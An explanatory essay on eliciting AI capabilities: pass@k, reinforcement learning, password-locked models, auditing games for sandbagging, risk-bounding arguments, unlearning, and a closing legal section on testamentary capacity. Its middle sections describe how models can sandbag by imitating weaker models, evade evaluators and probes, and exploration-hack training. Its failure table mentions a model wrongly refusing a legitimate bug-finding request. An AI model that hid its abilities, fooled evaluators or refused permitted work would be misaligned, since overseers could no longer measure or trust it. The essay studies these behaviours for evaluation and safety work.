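AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* states that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It cites no source, but the figures match those in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). They reviewed methods for improving models after training and found that most were worth more than five times the training compute, and some more than twenty.

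They called this measure the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using some method, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

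Measured by the same method, worked examples helped as much as using more than 26 times the compute on one set of language tasks, and less on others. Step-by-step thinking was equivalent to more than 9 times the compute on many tests. Using a trained checker to choose among 100 solutions was equivalent to more than 26 times the compute on a mathematics test, but made the system 200 times as expensive to run.

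Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results rather than from their own experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most figures are minimums, so "five to twenty" isn't really a range. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, for example, improved scores on tests of following instructions as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Unlike extra training compute, which tends to help with most tasks, a calculator helps only with some.

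The estimates also cover only models from 2023 or earlier. Including worked examples in the prompt was among the most valuable methods then, but it can now lower the scores of models that generate reasoning by default. The claim is reasonable for those older models, but evaluators can't use it to predict how much elicitation will help a particular model today.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a problem, they usually estimate this as

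pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance that ten attempts picked at random miss both is (90/100) × (89/99), or about 81 per cent. Pass@10 is therefore about 19 per cent.

A person who guesses blindly ten times on a four-choice question has a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, chance of being wrong every time. The chance that at least one guess is right, called pass@10, is therefore about 94 per cent. A high pass@k is evidence of ability only if guesses are unlikely to succeed.

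Pass@k also assumes that something can identify the right attempt. In programming, automatic tests often can. In other tasks, a user might take the most common answer, but this can't correct an error that a model makes every time, and Ku found that a vote among five answers made no meaningful difference to the models' scores.

The perfect score in the title of Ku's paper is partly a result of repeated attempts. Eight models took the 77-question exam under three prompts, and three of the 24 runs were perfect. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 right with the simplest prompt but 74 with the letter-only prompt. It scored 97.2 per cent on the larger set, and a model with that accuracy would get 77 out of 77 independent questions right about 11 per cent of the time.

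When the total token budget is fixed, more attempts also leave fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same number of tokens. With ten attempts, the average success rate rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

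Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that led to right answers. It improves scores on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it adds reasoning ability or makes an existing ability more reliable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original, or base, models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but reduces the number of problems it can solve at all.

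An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Base model, pass@256 | Trained model, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 3% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a reason for losses such as the one on problem B. Training uses a limited number of attempts at each problem. If none of them contains the rare correct solution, training can push the model towards a more common wrong approach.

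Guessing could produce the same crossover. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition used in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64 per cent. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand on problems that the models rarely solved. On an easier set, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

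*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning and may have made mistakes, but it checked far more attempts than Yue and colleagues could by hand.

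The outcome may also depend on how the training works. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its single-attempt score kept rising. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32, and suggests that reinforcement learning adds little when a model has already trained on solutions to the same problems. Such earlier training can't fully explain the result of Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics models had no intermediate training of this kind. The 32 attempts in *RL Excursions* may also be too few to reveal a crossover.

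*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found improvements up to k = 256, but a teacher guided the model on the hardest problems. This fits the view of Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model can learn new kinds of reasoning from a stronger one.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines whether gains in single-attempt scores reflect new knowledge. It counts a gain as new only if the base model finished eight attempts at the problem and got them all wrong. It attributes the gains mostly to the trained models finishing their answers and being more reliable, and only rarely to their solving new problems. The criterion can overcount new knowledge, since a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail eight times in a row 43 per cent of the time, which makes the finding that new knowledge is rare more convincing.

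Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's ability if the model would eventually solve it given unlimited attempts. By that standard, even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, can solve any problem with a written answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead requires a minimum proportion of attempts to be right, so a few lucky guesses among many attempts are not enough.

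The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, although it sometimes adds new ones. But if a capability is something a model can do reliably, training that raises the success rate on a single attempt from 5 to 60 per cent can create a capability, even if the base model would eventually have found the same solution. Even without this training, someone who can check hundreds of attempts automatically may be able to use the base model's rare successes.

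### Fair comparisons

Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions that suit each best, and ARC Prize now reports scores of this kind alongside those from its shared harness. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models with the same procedure over a wide range of budgets, because newer models often make better use of large ones, an advantage that a single low limit can hide. AISI therefore states the limit when it reports a trend. In February 2026, it estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months.

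Comparisons with people need the same care, because instructions and practice can determine the result, as they did in Lampinen's experiment on nested sentences. In ARC-AGI-3, neither people nor models get instructions for the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each person could solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

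With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The median for each level counts only players who completed it. The model could keep written notes while the people had no scratch pad, but people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, which the model could do only with the Provider Adapter.

People also got some practice, because they attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session and could apply what they learned in one game to the next. The Standard harness lets a model keep its notes only within a single game. To equalize practice, a tester could let the model carry its notes between games or give each person only one game.

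## When does failure show that a capability is absent?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that test conditions can account for much of a low score. Test conditions can also account for a complete failure. Suppose a model tries 60 times to find a bug in a program and fails every time. It may be unable to find the bug, but there are four other possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens in the test | What might change the result |
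|---|---|---|
| No capability | The model has no method that would find the bug | Teaching it one |
| Poor elicitation | The model needs to run the program but has no tool for it | Tools, clearer instructions or a larger token budget |
| Refusal | The model mistakes the request for an attempted break-in and declines | A version trained not to refuse |
| Sandbagging | The model performs below its ability, by strategy or because of its training | Training on correct solutions |
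| Too few attempts | The model finds the bug about once in 200 tries | More attempts |

A failure can have more than one explanation. Refusals are usually the easiest to recognize because they appear in the output, but a model trained not to refuse openly may give deliberately poor answers instead.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example of poor elicitation making an ability seem lost. GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at holding back advice in conversations where the user needed support, but a single instruction to listen and not advise unless asked brought it back to GPT-4.1's level. The instruction also told GPT-5 when to hold back, so the result doesn't show that it can judge this for itself.

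### What repeated failures can rule out

Statistics can help with the last explanation in the table. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the true success rate were above 4.9 per cent, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same threshold, 5 per cent.

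A success rate below this bound can still matter. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of failing 60 times in a row. But someone who could make 300 attempts, and check them automatically, would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A tester needs 299 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

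Repeated attempts at the same problem may provide less evidence than the same number of attempts at different problems. Suppose the 60 attempts were three tries at each of 20 bugs, and the model either always finds a given bug or always misses it. The tester then has only 20 independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such bugs the model can find is 14 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the prompt, tools and token budget in the test. Sixty failures with a limit of 10 million tokens don't rule out success with 50 million. A model that is sandbagging may fail every time, however often the tester repeats the test. Even 1,000 failed samples don't show that the model hasn't stored the answer, since a probe can rank the correct answer first when none of those samples contain it.

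### Capabilities hidden on purpose

Researchers need models whose abilities they already know to find out how often elicitation misses a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains the password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

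On one definition, a model has a capability if it performs the task well under some reasonable prompt. The word "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability, as Harding and Sharadin's calculator prompt does. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. For example, a model may perform a task well only when the prompt includes a password. Because the password contains no information about the task, good performance with it shows what the model can already do.

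For programming, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give good solutions when given a password and poor ones, like those of a 1-billion-parameter model, without it. They made similar password-locked models for other tasks, including mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers without using the password.

On tasks with long answers, a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter provides much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one type of problem could restore performance on others, even some that had been locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognize good answers, reinforcement learning often worked too.

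Poor examples were less effective. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed it but didn't reach their own full performance, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Testers who can't produce good solutions themselves may therefore underestimate a model that can.

The way a capability is hidden also matters. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to make a second kind of locked model. Circuit-breaking was originally meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output. They tested both kinds of model with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states as it runs.

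On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full capability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. A tester who checked prompts on multiple-choice questions and then used them to test programming would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models couldn't program. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, and found signs that combining methods helps.

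Elicitation that works on password-locked models may not work in harder cases. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes newer test models that keep withholding answers under the same elicitation.

### Whether evaluators can detect sandbagging

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't know whether a model is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, tested whether evaluators could tell which of five models were sandbagging. One team prepared the models, and a second team, which didn't know how they had been prepared, estimated the probability that each was sandbagging. To be right, the second team had to give at least 90 per cent to a sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent to any other.

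They had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which they could also train the models. The table shows the probabilities they gave.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer-security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Didn't sandbag, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
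| Maple | Didn't sandbag, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Didn't sandbag; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. They may have exaggerated their confidence, since they needed to reach 90 per cent to win, but their ranking was also poor. After the first phase, they reported that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed".

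Cedar was hard to catch because the first team had trained it to imitate the outputs of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8 instead of 11, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Yew, by contrast, raised suspicion because it was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, and the evaluators expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

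Prompting also misled the evaluators. Different prompts raised the scores of different models, and models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved as much as those that were. Probes trained to detect deception correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the evaluators didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* notes similar weaknesses in other work, where probe results varied between models and probes were less effective on new types of deception.

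Training on one correct example of a test task was the most effective method. It restored Cedar's hidden performance. The evaluators ran out of time to try it on Oak, but it would have exposed Oak too. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on the security tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. However, the same kind of training raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab wasn't hiding anything. Training on a different task helped expose Cedar but not Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task.

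Removing sandbagging may therefore be easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task before measuring what they can do. An evaluator who only wants to measure how well a model can perform doesn't need to know whether sandbagging or a bad prompt caused its low first score.

The study covered only ten models, five of them in an easier trial, and one team of evaluators. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform without first reasoning about it. A model that does reason about it may be easier to catch. In the tests in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the thinking of models that underperformed almost always contained an explicit decision to answer wrongly, which would have been clear evidence for anyone who could read it.

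A model's pattern of answers may help show that it is failing deliberately when its reasoning doesn't. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions regardless of their content. Shuffling the options made this pattern visible, but a more capable model could spread its wrong answers more naturally.

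### From failed elicitation to a limit on risk

A developer who can't show that a model isn't sandbagging might still argue that thorough elicitation would have revealed any dangerous capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks this argument into premises. To set an upper limit on the harm a model could do in a particular deployment, the developer chooses a measure of harm, tests the model on similar tasks, tries to bring out its best performance, and uses the results to estimate what could happen in use.

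When the concern is misuse by people, the argument from failed tests depends on whether the testers are at least as skilled and well resourced as the people they represent. A hundred full-time contractors can probably do more with a model than a lone terrorist. But no team can represent everyone who might later improve a model whose parameters are public. When tools or training methods improve, the developer has to test again.

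The harder problem is a model that underperforms in testing and does better in deployment. Redwood Research considers two ways to rule this out, each of which requires three premises. A developer can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version of the model trained to comply with every request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

| Method | Premise | How the premise could be false |
|---|---|---|
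| Prompting | The developer has listed every plausible cause of underperformance | The model has a habit nobody considered, such as copying how a person would do the task when it knows a better way |
| Prompting | Helpful-only training has removed most of these causes | The model underperforms on only a few important tasks, which the training didn't include |
| Prompting | The remaining causes are unlikely | The model is capable of sandbagging, and nobody can predict its scores well enough to notice |
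| Fine-tuning | A model that underperforms in the test also does so in training | It underperforms only on the test tasks |
| Fine-tuning | Training penalizes underperformance | Human graders can't tell the model's best work from worse work |
| Fine-tuning | Training removes the underperformance it penalizes | There are too few examples, or the model avoids trying its best strategies |

A developer could support the third premise by showing that the model can't come up with sandbagging as a strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it fails hard questions more often than easy ones. Redwood Research judged that the models of the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging, but this is harder to assume of current models. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently in tests and adjust their performance to match a weaker system.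 A normal pattern of scores is also weak evidence, since Cedar copied the pattern of a real model.

The fourth premise can fail even when a developer splits the tasks at random. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags only on the one that involves colluding with other models. If that task is in the test half, training never corrects the sandbagging. Oak behaved much like this. A model might also recognize that it didn't write the training examples, imitate them during training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

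Human examples can also limit what training brings out. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so a model trained to copy people's methods might do worse than it could with its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model avoids its best strategies, which is known as exploration hacking, training may never reinforce them. People could suggest strategies and check whether the model follows them, but only if they can think of those strategies themselves.

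Password-locked models let a developer test the last two premises. They can't settle the question, because their makers designed them to underperform, and a model that came to sandbag in some other way might respond differently to training. The makers also have to know how to elicit a capability before they can hide it, so these experiments can't show whether elicitation would reveal a capability that nobody has yet seen.

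### When fine-tuning reveals and when it teaches

If fine-tuning raises a score, it may have revealed an existing capability or taught a new one. Oak scored 13 points higher on the security tasks with its password but about 35 points higher after training on one example. The difference of about 22 points could be ability that the password didn't bring out, or something the example taught. Teaching is more clearly a possible explanation in noughts and crosses, another of the tests, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

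Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. It uses the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. In bits, the loss is log₂(1/P), where P is that probability, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is

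EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. The EDL is therefore the total extra loss during training compared with the finished model.

The table shows two invented models, each trained on 100 examples.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first example | 5 bits | 5 bits |
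| Loss on the other 99 | 1 bit each | Falls evenly to 1 bit |
| Total loss during training | 104 bits | 300 bits |
| Average loss on new examples | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| EDL | 4 bits | 200 bits |

The models start and finish equally good at the task, but A reaches its final level after one example. A probably had the skill already and only needed to learn that the task called for it. A low EDL doesn't prove this, since learning a new rule can also give a low EDL if the rule is very simple, such as "always answer yes".

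Donoway and colleagues therefore also track how EDL per example changes with training set size. It falls steadily when training reveals a capability, because later examples add little. If training instead teaches the capability, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model may need several pieces of knowledge before any of them is much use.

To use the method, an evaluator needs the loss on each training example before the model first trains on it, the loss on a separate set of test examples, and results for training sets of several sizes. The training method must stay the same throughout. The evaluator should score only the answer, because learning the output format can cause a misleading early drop in loss. If the evaluator shuffles the labels at random, the EDL should be close to zero.

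Donoway and colleagues also summarize experiments in which they first taught models a skill such as multiplication. A later task that used the skill then took about 10–100 times less information to learn. *Bits That Count* (2026) likewise finds that revealing a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to reveal it.

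EDL depends on the training method, applies so far only to supervised fine-tuning, and doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. Donoway and colleagues leave open the exact thresholds between revealing a capability and teaching it, so an evaluator can't classify a result just by checking whether its EDL is below a certain number.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* addresses this question by limiting how much of the model can change. Training only 10–100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is very little room for a new skill, although it may be enough to learn an output format.

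Whether fine-tuning examples reveal a capability or teach it matters less to someone who has the examples and can fine-tune the model. If one example is enough to produce a dangerous capability, the risk is much the same either way. But a capability the model already has may be available to people with much less data, computing power or expertise.

### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, a process called unlearning. The model then fails questions it used to answer, but the facts may still be in its parameters. If a tester retrains the model on those facts and it answers correctly again, the retraining may have taught it the facts a second time.

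Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
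4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

After unlearning, teaching a model when one event happened shouldn't help it date another event it knows nothing about. If its answers about the other event improve, the unlearning probably only made that fact harder to recall. This test works only if the facts are independent. Otherwise the improvement may come from learning patterns in the answers, which partly explains how OptiPrompt raised BERT's scores.

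Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. When unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities, this rate was at least 88 per cent for facts learned in the original training, whichever unlearning method they used, so most of the information was still in the model.

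Because the test was multiple choice, a recovery rate of 88 per cent overstates the share of facts that survived. Suppose each question has four options, the original model gets 60 per cent right, and the unlearned model gets 53 per cent right after retraining. The recovery rate is 53/60, or 88 per cent. But guessing would give 25 per cent, so the unlearned model has recovered 28 of the original 35 points above chance, or 80 per cent. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42 per cent, by guessing.

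Unlearning may look more effective if researchers test it on facts they have just added by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that such facts were harder to recover than facts from the original training, which are the ones developers usually want to remove.

If retraining had failed to bring the facts back, they might have been gone, or another method might still have recovered them. A developer could be more confident that a model lacked a fact if the fact had never been in its training data. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and retrain from scratch because the datasets are so large. Even a model trained on filtered data might work out a missing fact from others it had learned. A test would therefore need facts that are practically impossible to infer, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

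## Must a person remember without prompting to be legally competent?

When a model fails a task unaided, the tester has to decide whether success with help would count. Courts face a similar question when they judge whether someone had the mental capacity to make a will. In several American states, they ask whether the person could remember the relevant facts without prompting. English judges give memory less weight. For most other decisions in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires practicable help before anyone concludes that a person can't decide.

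### The will of Henry Parish

The American wording spread from a dispute over the will of Henry Parish, a rich, childless New York merchant. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Delafield v. Parish* (1862), Parish made a will in 1842, when he valued his estate at $732,879. He left about $331,000 to his wife, legacies to relatives and friends, and the rest to his brothers, Daniel and James. In July 1849 he had a stroke. He lived for almost seven more years, and most of the evidence suggested that he never spoke an intelligible word again.

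In those years he signed three codicils, or amendments to his will, each at his wife's suggestion. The first gave her property worth about $200,000. The second, in September 1853, gave her about $349,000 more and revoked a legacy to Daniel. The third, in June 1854, gave her the remainder that would have gone to the brothers. The court had to decide whether the second and third codicils were valid.

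Parish communicated by sounds and gestures with his left hand. The people around him took these to mean that he wanted something, suggested topics until one seemed right, then asked questions and watched for a nod. He often nodded and then shook his head at the same question. His wife was his usual interpreter, but even she sometimes gave up. One of his doctors testified that Parish "could express no thought except by asking questions". The court reasoned that if he couldn't say he wanted to destroy a will, he couldn't say he wanted to make one, so his supposed wishes depended entirely on the interpreter.

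The judges looked for signs of thought that didn't depend on other people's questions. Parish still had full use of his left hand, but when friends got him to try writing, he produced only scrawls, and he did no better with block letters. Friends also suggested that he use a dictionary, but apparently nobody gave him the chance. The court took the failures as evidence that he had nothing to express. It counted even the untried dictionary against him, as a sign that he couldn't read.

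That inference was weak, because a stroke can cause aphasia, which can damage speech, writing and reading together while leaving other kinds of thinking largely intact. The court had better reason to doubt the witnesses who claimed to understand Parish, because none of them had tested whether their impressions were right. They could, for example, have shown the same gestures to someone who didn't know what he was supposed to want and asked that person to interpret them. Pfungst used a similar control with Clever Hans.

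The court also relied on changes in Parish's behaviour. Friends had known him as mild and courteous, but after the stroke he threatened his wife with his crutch and tried to climb a pipe on the front of his house. The court concluded that the stroke had destroyed his mental powers and upheld the lower courts' decision to reject both codicils. The codicils would have failed even if the evidence had been evenly balanced, because anyone relying on a will had to prove that the testator was capable. The court required especially clear proof because the main beneficiary had arranged the codicils.

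### What "without prompting" guards against

The court held that a testator must understand the condition of his property, his relations to the people who might expect to inherit, and the effect of the will. He also needs enough "active memory to collect in his mind, without prompting," the facts on which the decision depends, and must hold them there long enough to see how they relate and form a rational judgment. In psychologists' terms, this requires free recall followed by brief retention.

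A will made with prompting may express the wishes of the person who does the prompting. Twice, Parish's signs seemed to mean that he wanted to cancel legacies to his brothers' children, worth $130,000 in total. Each time his wife's lawyer discouraged the change, and they dropped the subject. If they had understood him correctly, the codicils left out something he wanted, and his willingness to give way showed how easily others could direct him. A person who can only agree or disagree also depends on which questions people ask, and can't keep Daniel in the will if nobody asks whether Daniel should still inherit.

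Judge Redfield of Vermont used the phrase before the Parish case, in *Converse v. Converse* (1849), writing that anyone making a contract needs more than "mere passive memory". He usually told juries that a will takes less mental ability than a sale, because the two sides of a sale have opposing interests, while a testator is normally free to follow his own views. But he added that a testator may also be surrounded by people who want his property. In the same opinion, Redfield approved the trial judge's instruction to the jury. As the New York court quoted it, the test was whether the testator could understand his property, his beneficiaries and how the will divided the property between them, with no mention of prompting.

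### How later courts used the phrase

Maine's highest court adopted the New York wording in 1895 in *Hall v. Perry*. Whitehouse used it to uphold the will of Margaret Perry, who had left her house to her adopted son for his lifetime and then to his daughter. Two witnesses testified that she had told them two and a half years earlier she intended him to have the house. Whitehouse also thought the will's detailed provisions, such as gifts of particular pieces of furniture to particular people, pointed to an active memory.

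Whitehouse noted that an old person who cannot follow a complicated contract may still be able to give simple directions for a will. He also quoted an earlier New York case, according to which a weakened mind that can still act rationally "calls for protection and aid to further its wishes". He therefore saw no conflict between requiring unprompted memory and helping someone who already knows what she wants.

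A New York appeal of 1900 shows that pressure to make a will doesn't count as prompting in this sense. The testator, Richardson, was seriously ill with heart disease. He told a friend that people "had been urging him to make a will", and the friend advised him to provide for his wife. Richardson had already tried to give her $50,000 by cheque, but his brokers refused to honour it. His nurse read the finished will to him because he had trouble with his glasses. The judge, Ingraham, quoted the test from the Parish case and found that Richardson met it. Other people had raised the subject, but Richardson knew his property and family, thought about the question for several days and reached his own decision.

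The need for prompting counted against a will in the Wisconsin case *Will of Valley v. Valley* (Fairchild, 1930). The testator's parents or sister had cared for him all his life. He could do simple manual work and recognize his relatives, but he couldn't rent out a house or bargain for wages. He understood that he owned his house when someone told him. The trial judge found that he couldn't form and carry out a plan to make a will without prompting, and that the will had come from two other people, Tom and Flora. The judge still upheld the will, apparently because the property was simple.

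The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed that decision. Fairchild quoted the New York test and held that the man lacked the memory it required. He compared the case to an earlier one in which a weakened testator had only nodded when others told him the terms of his will. The phrase was central to the court's reasoning, but the will might well have failed without it, because the court also found that the man didn't appreciate what the will would do. That finding would defeat a will under almost any test.

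Hallows, a later chief justice of the same court, traced Wisconsin's test to the Parish case. Arkansas courts similarly require a testator to be able to keep the extent and condition of his property in memory without prompting.

### Lack of capacity and undue influence

A person lacks capacity if she can't make the decision. In a case of undue influence, she could have decided for herself, but someone else's pressure overrode her judgment. Another opinion in the Parish litigation, also reported as *Delafield v. Parish*, distinguishes two grounds for attacking the codicils, that Parish was incompetent and that his wife had obtained them by fraud and improper influence. The Court of Appeals decided the case on the ground of incapacity.

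A court judges capacity by what the testator could understand and remember, but to judge undue influence it must also look at what other people did. Ingraham considered the two questions separately in Richardson's case. He found it natural that a wife should want her husband to provide for her, and saw no sign that anyone had controlled Richardson's choice.

Prompting can be relevant to claims of both incapacity and undue influence. If a testator can name his children only after his daughter has listed them, a court may doubt his memory. If the daughter then tells him that she will stop visiting unless he leaves her the house, she may have influenced him unduly even if his memory is perfect. Proving one claim doesn't prove the other, but the same facts often support both because weakness makes people easier to lead.

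### Capacity as the ability to understand

The main English test of capacity to make a will comes from Cockburn's judgment in *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). A testator must understand what making a will does and the extent of his property, and must appreciate the claims of people he ought to consider. No mental disorder may distort that judgment or influence the will. John Banks had spent time in an asylum and believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him. In December 1863 he told a lawyer that he wanted his property to go to his niece. Cockburn upheld the will because the delusions had no bearing on how Banks disposed of his property.

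Banks had help choosing who should carry out the will. When the lawyer asked him, he asked his niece, who suggested one person, and someone else in the room suggested another. Banks agreed to both. Cockburn described this without treating it as an objection. Banks had sent for the lawyer, produced an earlier will that favoured his late sister, and asked to leave his property to his niece in the same way. The main gift was his own idea, and the others only supplied names for a secondary role.

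Cockburn quoted with approval an American judgment on failing minds, though memory wasn't the main issue in the case. Under that judgment, a testator's memory "may be very imperfect", and he may forget the names of people he knows well or repeat questions that someone has just answered. But he must still be capable of recollecting his property and the people he wants to benefit, so the test differs less from the New York one than it first appears to. Cockburn's court and the New York court both relied on *Harwood v Baker*, an English decision of 1840 on whether a dying man had been capable of recollecting his relatives and their claims.

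The Court of Appeal considered memory directly in 2014, in a case summarized in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Simon v Byford*. Mrs Simon, who had mild to moderate dementia, made a new will at her 88th birthday party. Her earlier will had given her son Robert a flat and shares in the family company, as well as part of the rest, but the new one divided nearly everything equally among her four children. She had forgotten the terms of the earlier will and why she had favoured Robert, so he argued that she lacked capacity.

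Lord Justice Lewison rejected the argument. He said that capacity depends on whether a person has the potential to understand, so it "is not to be equated with a test of memory". He said he had once known the dates of all the kings and queens of England but would now have to look them up. Mrs Simon could likewise have looked up her earlier will. According to Law Journals' report of the case, the trial judge said she could have understood its provisions if she had asked to see it.

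Robert also argued that she needed to remember that the shares would help him prevent a deadlock in the company. Lewison replied that a testator has to understand the immediate effect of a will, but not all its indirect consequences or what other people own. Since Mrs Simon did remember the extent of her own estate, the case didn't test what would happen to a testator who couldn't. However, Lewison thought that signing a deed of gift and the conversations that followed had helped her remember.

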